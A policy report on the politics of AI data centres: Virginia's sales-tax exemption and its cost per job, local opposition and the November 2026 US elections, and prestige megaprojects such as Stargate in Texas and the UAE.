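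A high multiplier may simply mean that there are few direct jobs to divide by. JLARC's 4,400 direct operating jobs exclude contractors who work at data centres full-time. Its estimate for fiscal 2023 is over 8,000 when they are included. Data centres also spend much more on electricity and equipment than on wages, so they buy a lot from other companies per employee.

### Tax relief per job

Virginia law forbids officials to publish figures that would identify a company, so the figures here are for JLARC's typical building, not a named site. It costs $250–325 million to build and equip, or $5–6.5 million for each of its 50 workers. The exemption initially saves the operator about $9–15.5 million, which is $180,000–310,000 per worker. The operator saves again whenever it replaces its servers, usually every five years.

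The statewide cost per job is higher. In fiscal 2025, operators saved $1.94 billion, or about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 jobs. Their savings rose by 50 per cent from the year before, but jobs rose by only 18 per cent. These are the operators' own figures, which no official had checked.

To qualify for Virginia's data centre tax exemption, an operator must normally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. But it needs only one agreement per locality, however many sites it has there, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers begin data center tax exemption review*. Additional sites can therefore bring more tax relief without a promise of more jobs.

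Washington State's auditors found a similar pattern around Seattle. Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026), in *2026 tax preference review*, report that data-centre owners and tenants there saved about $42.4 million in tax from 2023 to 2026 and added 53 permanent jobs. The savings came to about $800,000 per permanent job. Construction also supported nearly 300 temporary jobs.

Newer sites can cost states much more. Amazon announced an $11 billion campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, in April 2024, and the state exempted it from the 7 per cent sales tax for 50 years. *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) reports that Amazon's tax relief in Indiana rose from $50.5 million in 2024 to $561 million in 2025. At 7 per cent, the 2025 figure implies about $8 billion of tax-free purchases. Virginia's exemption expires in 2035 for most operators,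 while Amazon's exemption in Indiana lasts long enough for the company to replace its servers there nine or ten times.

### Whether the exemption pays for itself

Virginia's legislators expected the original 2008 exemption to cost up to $1.54 million a year, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. JLARC's latest review puts the exemption's average annual cost for fiscal 2021–25 at $811.5 million. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that the business the exemption attracted paid $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for every dollar of relief.

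In 2024, JLARC had put the return at 48 cents. Most of the fall since then comes from a changed assumption. Earlier reviews assumed that 90 to 100 per cent of data-centre activity would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. The new one assumes about 50 per cent, based on a statistical analysis of tax exemptions across the country. That change alone would reduce the 48 cents to between 24 and 27. A Georgia study attributed even less to its state's tax break, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*.

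These returns exclude local taxes, which are larger. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimated that investment in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would bring $5.35 billion in state and local revenue over five years, against $3.23 billion of tax relief. Assuming that 90 per cent of the investment would otherwise have gone elsewhere, it calculated that Virginia and its localities would have been $1.25 billion worse off without the exemption.

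The same calculation gives the opposite result if only half the investment depended on the exemption. Without it, Virginia and its localities would have collected half of the $5.35 billion and half of the $3.23 billion, or $4.29 billion in all, compared with the $2.11 billion they are left with under the exemption. Ending the exemption would have gained them about $2.2 billion. It would have lost them money only if more than about three-quarters of the investment had gone elsewhere.

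Local governments collect about two-thirds of the estimated revenue, while the state bears most of the cost. A legislator from a county with many data centres may therefore defend an exemption that is a bad deal for Virginia as a whole.

### Counties, utilities and investors

Loudoun County has about half of the state's data centres and reported $1.2 billion in property tax from them, which Heckt equates to 39 per cent of the county's budget. JLARC put data centres' share of Loudoun's local revenue in fiscal 2023 at 31 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in neighbouring Prince William County. Both counties have used the money to lower the tax on real estate, so homeowners with no ties to the industry also benefit. Mecklenburg County used its data-centre revenue to build schools.

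Much of this revenue comes from a yearly tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value as it ages. A county therefore needs operators to keep their buildings open and to keep replacing their servers. A limit on frontier training would do Loudoun's budget little harm if companies kept buying chips to serve customers, but a cap on computing power that stopped them replacing old chips would reduce the county's revenue within a few years.

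Utilities have a different kind of stake, because they build power lines and plants for data centres that may never use them. JLARC warned that other customers might have to cover the cost. In November 2025, Virginia's utility regulator approved new terms for Dominion Energy's largest customers. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60 per cent of the generation capacity, whether or not they use it. The terms protect the utility and its other customers from much of the cost of an AI slowdown, but they also give data-centre operators more to lose from one, since operators would still owe large electricity bills for idle buildings.

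Landowners have a stake mainly until they sell. AP (2026) reports that Amazon bought land in northern Virginia from George Washington University in March 2026, and the university can keep that money whatever happens to AI. Owners who still hope to sell are more exposed. At least 70 new sites were in development in September 2024, and some had no local approval yet.

Investors can lose money even if every existing data centre stays open, because they have paid for growth. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, cites a $27 billion data-centre deal by Meta as an example of aggressive financing. She also notes that AI-related investment accounted for about 40 per cent of US economic growth in 2025, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, acknowledged that a slowdown in this investment could risk a recession. A national politician may worry more about a recession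 than about 50 jobs in a district.

### Who defended the exemption

Early in 2026, the Virginia Senate voted to end the tax exemption on 1 January 2027, eight years early. The industry's lobby group, the Data Center Coalition, said this would "effectively halt investment". Members of several building trades unions rallied to keep the exemption, according to WTVR's *Virginia debates data center tax exemption* (2026). A member of the local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also opposed ending it.

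The unions had good reason to campaign. Demand from data centres had helped one electrical workers' union in northern Virginia expand its apprenticeship courses from 300 trainees to 500, and a fully trained electrician can earn $116,000 a year before overtime. New apprentices depend for future work on data centres that companies have not yet started to build. One contractor told JLARC that data centres made up nearly two-thirds of its backlog of work.

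But unions were on both sides. The president of the Virginia Education Association, which represents teachers, wanted to end the exemption and spend the money on schools and other services. Hardly anyone had a reason to fight the exemption at its forecast cost of $1.54 million a year, but it was worth a campaign when the cost reached nearly $2 billion. Self-undermining feedback can develop in this way as a subsidy grows. GMU CARE cites a poll in which about 72 per cent of Virginia voters opposed the exemption.

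The June budget deal still kept the exemption, but it added a tax on data centres' electricity of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028. The National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) explains that the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. That cap is almost a third of what operators saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025, so the tax offsets part of the exemption's value.

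Supporters of the exemption appealed to promises more than to jobs. Terry Kilgore, the Republican leader in the House of Delegates, said "We need to keep our word", as WVTF's *Legislators, advocates on Virginia's new data center tax and regulation scheme* (2026) reports. Governor Abigail Spanberger's office had also been wary of going back on commitments to companies that had invested. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a pause in his state's tax break because it would undermine projects already in development. In Coate and Morris's model, companies pay politicians to protect their sunk investment. In these cases, politicians also treated the investment itself as a reason to keep the policy, since breaking a promise could deter other companies.

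### What a slowdown would threaten

If an AI slowdown reduced building, construction workers would lose work first. Permanent staff would lose jobs and counties would lose tax revenue later, or not at all if existing data centres kept running and replacing their equipment. Virginia's new electricity tax puts the state in much the same position as the counties. Lawmakers expected the tax to raise $1.2 billion over two years, the most its cap allows. Revenue reaches the cap once data centres use about 6.2 gigawatts on average. Growth beyond that adds nothing to what the state collects from the tax, but the state would lose revenue if enough data centres shut down.

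Loudoun, the county with the most revenue to protect, has behaved as this reasoning predicts. In March 2025, its board made expansion harder by voting 7–2 to end automatic approval for new data centres, though it exempted applications filed before 12 February. Russett Perry, a state senator from Loudoun, also wanted to end the tax exemption, arguing that companies would still come because they want to be near one another and the federal government. Luke Torian, a delegate from Prince William, opposed ending it and said his area depended "tremendously" on data-centre revenue. Prince William is the fastest-growing market in the state, so more of its expected revenue may depend on future construction. But two politicians are a small sample, and residents' complaints about noise and power lines also influenced local decisions.

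The building unions' record suggests they would oppose any slowdown that stops construction. They have campaigned over taxes and electricity supply in Virginia and elsewhere. WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* describes an advocate for building trades workers in Georgia who supported a power company's expansion because of the jobs in data centres. None of this concerned AI safety, and the unions would have much less reason to oppose a limit on training that let construction continue. Some of their members also maintain and refit existing data centres, and would keep that work.

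A limit on training would probably affect northern Virginia less than other places, because many data centres there have to be close to their customers. JLARC notes that training can take place far from cities, which gives poorer rural areas a chance to attract data centres that could not otherwise go there. These areas have fewer other uses for the buildings, so their officials might resist a training limit more strongly than Loudoun's would.

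Exempting data centres already under construction, as Congress did for some wind and solar farms, would protect building workers only until those projects were finished. On a large campus that could take five years or more. The exemption would do less for apprentices, whose careers depend on later projects.

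## The 2026 US midterm elections and opposition to data centres

Data centre construction has given Virginia's electricians steady work, but it has also produced organised opposition across the United States. By autumn 2026, most Americans opposed having a new data centre near their homes. On 3 November, voters in dozens of towns restricted or banned data centres, and Democrats who had promised to rein in the industry won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Most opponents object to electricity bills, water use and noise, but companies can address many of these complaints without slowing AI development.

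### Projects blocked and delayed

Most figures for what opponents have achieved come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for large projects that have met opposition. They count a project as blocked if officials refuse permission or the developer withdraws because of opposition. They count it as delayed if the developer is still seeking approval but has fallen behind schedule.

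Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers about two years to March 2025. From April to June 2025 alone, Data Center Watch counted another 20 projects worth $98 billion, two-thirds of those it was tracking (Fortune, 2026). Its *Q1 2026* report lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for that quarter. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

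A few very large projects account for much of the money. In the first report, blocked projects made up $18 billion of the $64 billion, and a single development near Phoenix, Arizona, accounted for $14 billion of that. Its developer, Tract, withdrew the plan in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later. Data Center Watch treats the second plan as a new project, so the first still counts as blocked. One project in Prince William County, Virginia, made up more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects.

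Data Center Watch warns that power supply, regulation and market conditions can also hold up a project. It advises clients on political risk and sells the detailed data behind its later reports, so outsiders can't easily check its totals. But the totals leave out data centres that companies never propose because a town has already banned them. Truthout (2026) reported that more than 500 local governments had passed moratoriums or bans before the election.

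The number of opposition groups has grown too. Data Center Watch found 142 in its first report, which covered 28 states. By the end of 2025 it had found 396, and three months later 833, according to Fortune. Some of the early increase may come from searching more states. The latest count is 843, so growth seems to have slowed by mid-2026.

### Why people object

In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. In a follow-up survey, half of opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, including traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Concern about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers.

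Opinion worsened during the year. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares surveys from January and August:

| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

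Part of this change comes from people hearing about data centres for the first time, since the share who had never heard of them fell from 25 to 12 per cent. Among those who had heard of them, the share who thought they were bad for the environment rose from about 52 to 61 per cent. People who lived near a data centre held much the same views as everyone else, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026). Many opponents therefore probably formed their views from the news, campaigners or politicians rather than from living near a data centre.

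The complaint about bills has some basis. Tran cites the independent monitor of the electricity market covering much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, which attributed $9.3 billion of price increases in one year to demand from data centres. If households bore all of that, each would pay about $345 more a year, but businesses also buy electricity. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts for part of the increase.

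Concern about AI seems to explain little of the recent rise in opposition. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between two surveys about four months apart. The share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 per cent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 per cent. The thermostat model would predict this if people were reacting to the amount of construction rather than to AI.

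In the same survey, 29 per cent of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who never used it. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60 per cent of frequent users and 64 per cent of non-users. Having a personal stake in AI evidently doesn't make people want a data centre nearby.

Attitudes to AI and to local data centres are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Some opponents also mention AI unprompted. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI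 or the industry when asked to explain their opposition in their own words, compared with 28 per cent who mentioned the environment and 10 per cent who mentioned utility bills.

### Abbott's reversal in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, spent about a decade attracting companies with tax breaks and light regulation. In autumn 2025 he helped open an OpenAI data centre in Abilene and said "low-cost power, abundant power" was drawing the industry to Texas, according to the Post-Register's *What’s happening around the state*. That November he called Texas the epicentre of AI development.

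By July 2026 he was promising to push back against data centres in residential areas, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). He then halted new connections to the state's electricity grid and ordered an audit of planned projects, due to finish in December. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

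Critics said the pause had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and left out most mid-size projects. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and that officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit an attempt to protect his election chances. She promised a moratorium on all approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect residents. She won, ending more than 30 years of Republican governors in Texas.

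Abbott's change of position shows that a politician can turn against an industry within a year of celebrating its investment. The companies' sunk investment protected their existing data centres but not their access to permits for new ones. Abbott's defeat doesn't show that changing his position was a mistake, since he might have lost by more if he had kept courting the industry.

### The vote on 3 November

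Voters approved nearly all the local measures to restrict data centres, though counts of the measures differ. Redbud Consulting, a polling and data firm, tracked 47 referendums in 12 states. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reported on 7 November that, by the firm's count, voters had approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete. The New York Times counted 40 of 41 in ten states, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, give 44 of 47, which matches Redbud's count if two results were still missing.

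The one clear defeat for restrictions was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Across all the local measures, 77 per cent of votes favoured restrictions. About 266,000 people voted on them, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, and citizens' campaigns had put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so these were mostly small places with active opponents. But the result is close to national opinion, since 76 per cent of voters in NBC News's exit poll opposed a new data centre in their community.

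The measures differed in strength. Ohio had 21 of them, and Truthout reported that voters there approved outright bans in 11 municipalities and other regulations in seven more. Elsewhere, voters approved temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use or a requirement to hold a local vote before construction. The Washington Post, as quoted in The Week, argued that voters wanted "better terms" rather than an end to construction, which fits many of the measures but not the Ohio bans.

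In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by 50 to 45.1 per cent. Brown's advertisements had called Husted "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported more than $2.5 billion in tax exemptions for data-centre developers. He tried to change his image in 2026 with a bill to make operators pay the electricity and water costs they caused. His party's Senate campaign committee still called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

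### Campaign money

Candidates and other campaigners spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one. Many of the advertisements presumably covered other subjects too, but Democrats' spending shows how useful they thought the issue was.

Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, started with $140 million to support candidates who favoured AI, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly gave $50 million each. In Ohio, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies spent $55 million against Brown.

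Elon Musk, who owns data centres through his AI company, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who supported AI, according to Mother Jones. He said $158 million of this went to promoting Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Senate race in Texas. Musk has many other political interests, so it would be wrong to count all his spending as an AI company's defence of its investment.

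Some money from the AI industry supported regulation. Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor as of April 2026 was Anthropic, funded a network of committees that spent millions on candidates who emphasised AI safety. Employees of AI companies also collected small donations through the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger oversight. Tran notes that committees on both sides mostly talked about innovation, regulation and competition with other countries, while voters complained about local costs. The campaigns for AI safety and against data centres therefore had different funders and messages.

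Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that companies and their allies outspent citizens by about 100 to 1 on the local measures. The claim comes from one side, but if it's roughly right, the money had little effect. This fits the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's argument, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), that business loses power over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. The industry's money may be more useful in state legislatures, because few voters follow the details of tax exemptions.

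### Did data centres decide the election?

Opposition to a data centre can decide a local election. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. A single project can dominate an election in a small town, but a race for governor or senator involves many other issues.

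In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Many news reports combined these into a majority of 56 per cent. The Associated Press poll also found that about a quarter of voters considered data centres crucial, but far more said the same of government corruption or the cost of living. Caring about an issue also doesn't always change a vote. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data centre, and most of them still voted Republican.

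The August survey report argues that the issue did help Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives, compared with 25 per cent for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured views on data centres and voting intentions at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Some people may have decided to vote Democratic and then adopted the party's position on data centres.

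Democrats also did well almost everywhere. They gained Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina as well as Texas and Ohio, and won back many young, Hispanic and lower-income voters, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026). Most voters said that inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship, and many also wanted to oppose President Trump. Electricity bills are part of the cost of living, so the two issues may be impossible to separate. Keith Durkin, a professor who studied opinion in Ohio, warned against concluding that data centres directly caused candidates' defeats.

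A small effect could still have mattered in Ohio. Brown won by 4.9 points, so data centres would have decided the race if they had moved about one voter in 40 from Husted to him. These polls cannot establish or rule out an effect of that size. A better test would compare similar counties with and without proposed data centres, as researchers did for clean-energy projects. Such a comparison might still miss much of the effect, because people who live far from any data centre dislike them just as much.

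On this evidence, the data centre issue probably helped Democrats in some close races, but they would have done well without it. Politicians may conclude that it mattered more. In its memo on Husted, the Republican committee predicted that if he lost and data centres were blamed, politicians across the country would avoid them. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley had opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and he won the governorship. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

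### What the winners have done since

Most of the winners don't take office until January 2027, so by early December they had mostly announced plans. Hinojosa's plan is the clearest. She intends to keep approvals frozen after she takes office on 19 January, until the legislature passes new rules. She wants operators to hire union workers, protect local water and pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). She also wants to end the confidentiality agreements that hide details of projects from residents.

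The governor can probably extend the moratorium without the legislature, because Abbott's pause began as an executive order. Ending tax breaks or giving communities a veto would need legislation, and Republicans still control the Senate. But on 12 November Senator Charles Perry filed a bill on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks, with enough joint authors to form a Senate majority, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The bill's rules would take effect in September 2027. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved.

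Politicians elsewhere have concentrated on tax breaks and local consent. Crowley wants to abolish Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centres and is considering requiring community support before a project goes ahead. Before the election, the governors of Illinois and Maryland had proposed halting new tax incentives, and Arizona's governor had promised to end them. In Indianapolis, a council committee voted 11–2 on 9 November to recommend rejecting about $113 million in tax breaks for one data centre, and the full council was due to vote in December. Most of these are still proposals, and Virginia's legislators kept the state's exemption even though most voters opposed it.

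The industry and its supporters responded by offering to share more of the benefits. Days before the election, Trump suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". Two days after it, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Amazon has promised to disclose more about its water use, and Google has said it will stop asking officials to sign confidentiality agreements.

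### A constituency for AI safety?

Opponents of data centres now form a counter-constituency to the companies that build them, so the situation in Coate and Morris's lobbying model, where only the firm can organise, no longer holds. But a group that limits construction may not want to limit how companies use the computers inside. Hinojosa told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers", and objected to how they were taking advantage of Texas, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). She would presumably approve a data centre that met her terms even if its owner used it to train a dangerous model.

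Companies can afford many of these terms. Paying for new power lines adds little to the cost of a project full of expensive chips, and better cooling can reduce water use. These measures would remove the main objections of people who worry about bills or drought, though not of those who dislike noise or want to keep farmland. Opposition might then shrink without any change in how companies develop or test AI. The terms could even make construction harder to reverse, because a town that receives a yearly payment has a reason to defend its data centre.

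Companies can also move, as Tract did in Arizona. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects state rules to divide the country into areas that accept data centres and areas that don't. Training is easier to move than services that must respond quickly to customers, so bans in some areas might affect frontier training less than ordinary computing. Some projects could go abroad, where US regulators would have less control over them, although Trump has threatened to penalise US companies that build there.

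Restrictions in many states at once would be harder to avoid. Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Goldman Sachs put the share in all states likely to impose restrictions at about 45 per cent. Delays on that scale could make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which could slow AI development even if no one had chosen to slow it. Companies would still decide how to divide their computing power between training new models and serving customers, and they might cut safety research before either.

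A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving construction to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to impose one, and Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported the idea. That is less than a tenth of Congress, and Trump supports construction. Even if the bill became law, companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

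The strongest reason to expect an alliance between AI safety and data-centre campaigners is that each side has something the other lacks. About two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, but few of them belong to a group that campaigns for it. Opponents of data centres have hundreds of local groups, which politicians now fear. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the election by calling for the new House to make AI regulation a top priority. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also linked the vote to fears about AI, although he mentioned lost jobs and energy prices rather than catastrophic accidents.

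An alliance between AI safety campaigners and local opponents of data centres would need to last after local disputes are settled. Data Center Watch says small grassroots groups usually form around a single project, so many may dissolve once the developer leaves or agrees to their terms. The building unions have a lasting reason to oppose these groups, because union members need new projects every year. If the campaigners want the groups as allies, they will probably have to recruit them while the disputes are still going on, and persuade them to ask for something that lower electricity bills wouldn't provide.

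## State-backed AI megaprojects and government prestige

National leaders like to announce data centres, even though many people dislike having them near their homes. At the White House in January 2025, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centres. Three weeks later in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised money for European "AI gigafactories". Such projects employ few people once they are running, but they can be hard to stop because a leader who has called a project a national achievement will look foolish if it closes.

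### Reputation, status and security

A leader who launches a project in person gives opponents an easy way to measure failure. Cancelling the project makes the failure immediate news and publicly ties it to the leader, while the costs of continuing at a loss build up slowly in budgets that few voters read and may fall to a later government. The leader's own judgement may also suffer, since people responsible for a failing decision tend to commit more to it, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

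Political scientists call the penalty for abandoning a public commitment an audience cost. Michael Tomz measured it in a 2007 survey experiment about an invented military crisis. Disapproval of the US president was 16 percentage points higher among respondents who read that he threatened to intervene and then backed down than among those who read that he stayed out. In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that voters punish a president less for backing down if he explains that new information changed his mind. These studies concerned military threats, but a leader could probably stop a data centre project with less disapproval by pointing to new evidence of danger than by admitting that the plan was too ambitious.

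National status is a separate reason to continue these projects. Status is relative to rival countries, so each country would lose less of it if all of them slowed down than if it stopped alone. Officials also cite security, claiming for example that a country can't safely rely on foreign chips. A new leader still faces the security problem, even with no stake in a predecessor's reputation.

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh for which the university had already spent £31 million on a building. The new ministers had no reputation at stake in the projects and said their predecessors had never budgeted for them. Ten months later they promised up to £750 million for their own Edinburgh supercomputer, so there were evidently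 still reasons to build one besides protecting a government's reputation.

### What research on megaprojects shows

The best-known figures on large projects come from the Danish scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. In 2002, he and two colleagues compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. Overruns averaged 28 per cent overall, about 45 per cent for railways and 20 per cent for roads. For *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner drew on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the expected benefits. Flyvbjerg blames optimism, promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, and politicians' pleasure in building monuments to themselves.

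Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed the 2002 findings in a 2018 article. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, when designs are often incomplete, so the cost of a station added later counts as an overrun. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the signing of the construction contract. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also argue that an overrun can't prove that anyone lied. Flyvbjerg replies that the decision to build is the right starting point because that is when politicians commit themselves. He has the better case on prestige, because leaders announce the early figure. But the 2002 sample contains only finished projects, so it can't show whether prestige saved any from cancellation.

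There is little direct evidence on whether such projects survive. Martin Williams (2017) studied roughly 14,000 small public works in Ghana, such as schools and clinics, and found that local governments never finished about a third of those they started. He attributes this mainly to unstable bargains among politicians over which project gets money next. Past spending evidently doesn't guarantee that a project survives, though few of these projects were tied to a president's reputation.

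James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik (2005) offer a theory of why politicians might prefer wasteful projects. If only one politician would finish a wasteful project, its beneficiaries have a reason to keep that politician in power. A profitable project gives them no such reason, because any government would finish it. On this theory, a prestige project would be most at risk when the government changes, as it was in Edinburgh.

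Data centres also differ from railways and bridges because companies build them as a series of separate halls. A half-built bridge is useless, but a government can cancel the later phases of a data centre and still celebrate opening the first.

### Stargate in the United States

Stargate began as a private investment plan by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Trump endorsed it and promised fast permits. He called it "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history", according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had started in 2024, so part of what he endorsed was already under way.

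OpenAI says it has already reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But the total includes contracts as well as working data centres, and OpenAI signed for 3 of the 10 gigawatts within 90 days. In Abilene, two of the eight buildings were running in March 2026, and the full campus will have about 1.2 gigawatts.

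Oracle and OpenAI have also dropped parts of the plan, including an expansion of Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* cites Bloomberg's report that financing problems, power delays and revised demand forecasts contributed. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but a Bloomberg reporter then confirmed that the expansion lease would not go ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Their separate agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere remained on track. OpenAI also paused a British project because of energy costs and abandoned a site in Norway. None of this embarrassed Trump much, because the national total was still rising.

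If Stargate stopped, the losses would fall first on companies and their lenders. At the New Mexico site, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Trump could blame the companies, which would be harder with Intel because his government bought shares in it. His endorsement of Stargate might make him slower to impose a limit on AI, but it doesn't oblige him to rescue a developer that runs out of money.

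State officials can matter more than the president to a particular site. On 19 November 2026, Texas approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for a Stargate campus in Shackelford County (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Abbott's two-month pause in such permits had just ended. Governor-elect Hinojosa has promised a new pause, but she will take office with the permit already granted and construction well under way.

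### The Abu Dhabi campus

The state is much closer to the project in the United Arab Emirates, where Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading it. The plan, announced during Trump's visit in May 2025, was for a 5-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres of desert. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners.

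Cabral (2026) reports in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, described the campus as "something that no one has the audacity to dream of" and compared its size to Monaco's. The estimated cost had risen from about $20 billion in 2025 to more than $30 billion. Al Olama gave the new figure for the whole campus, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. At that rate, all five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion.

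The UAE has also tied its foreign policy to the campus. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centres. "We are not hedging," its ambassador to Washington said in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Cancelling the campus would waste money and cast doubt on the UAE's choice to align with the United States.

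Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In response, officials quietly began redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites with air defences and some underground buildings, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

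ALEC, the contractor for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate, said early in 2026 that the buildings were up and electrical work had begun, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. G42 had promised to open this capacity that year. By late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, and everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

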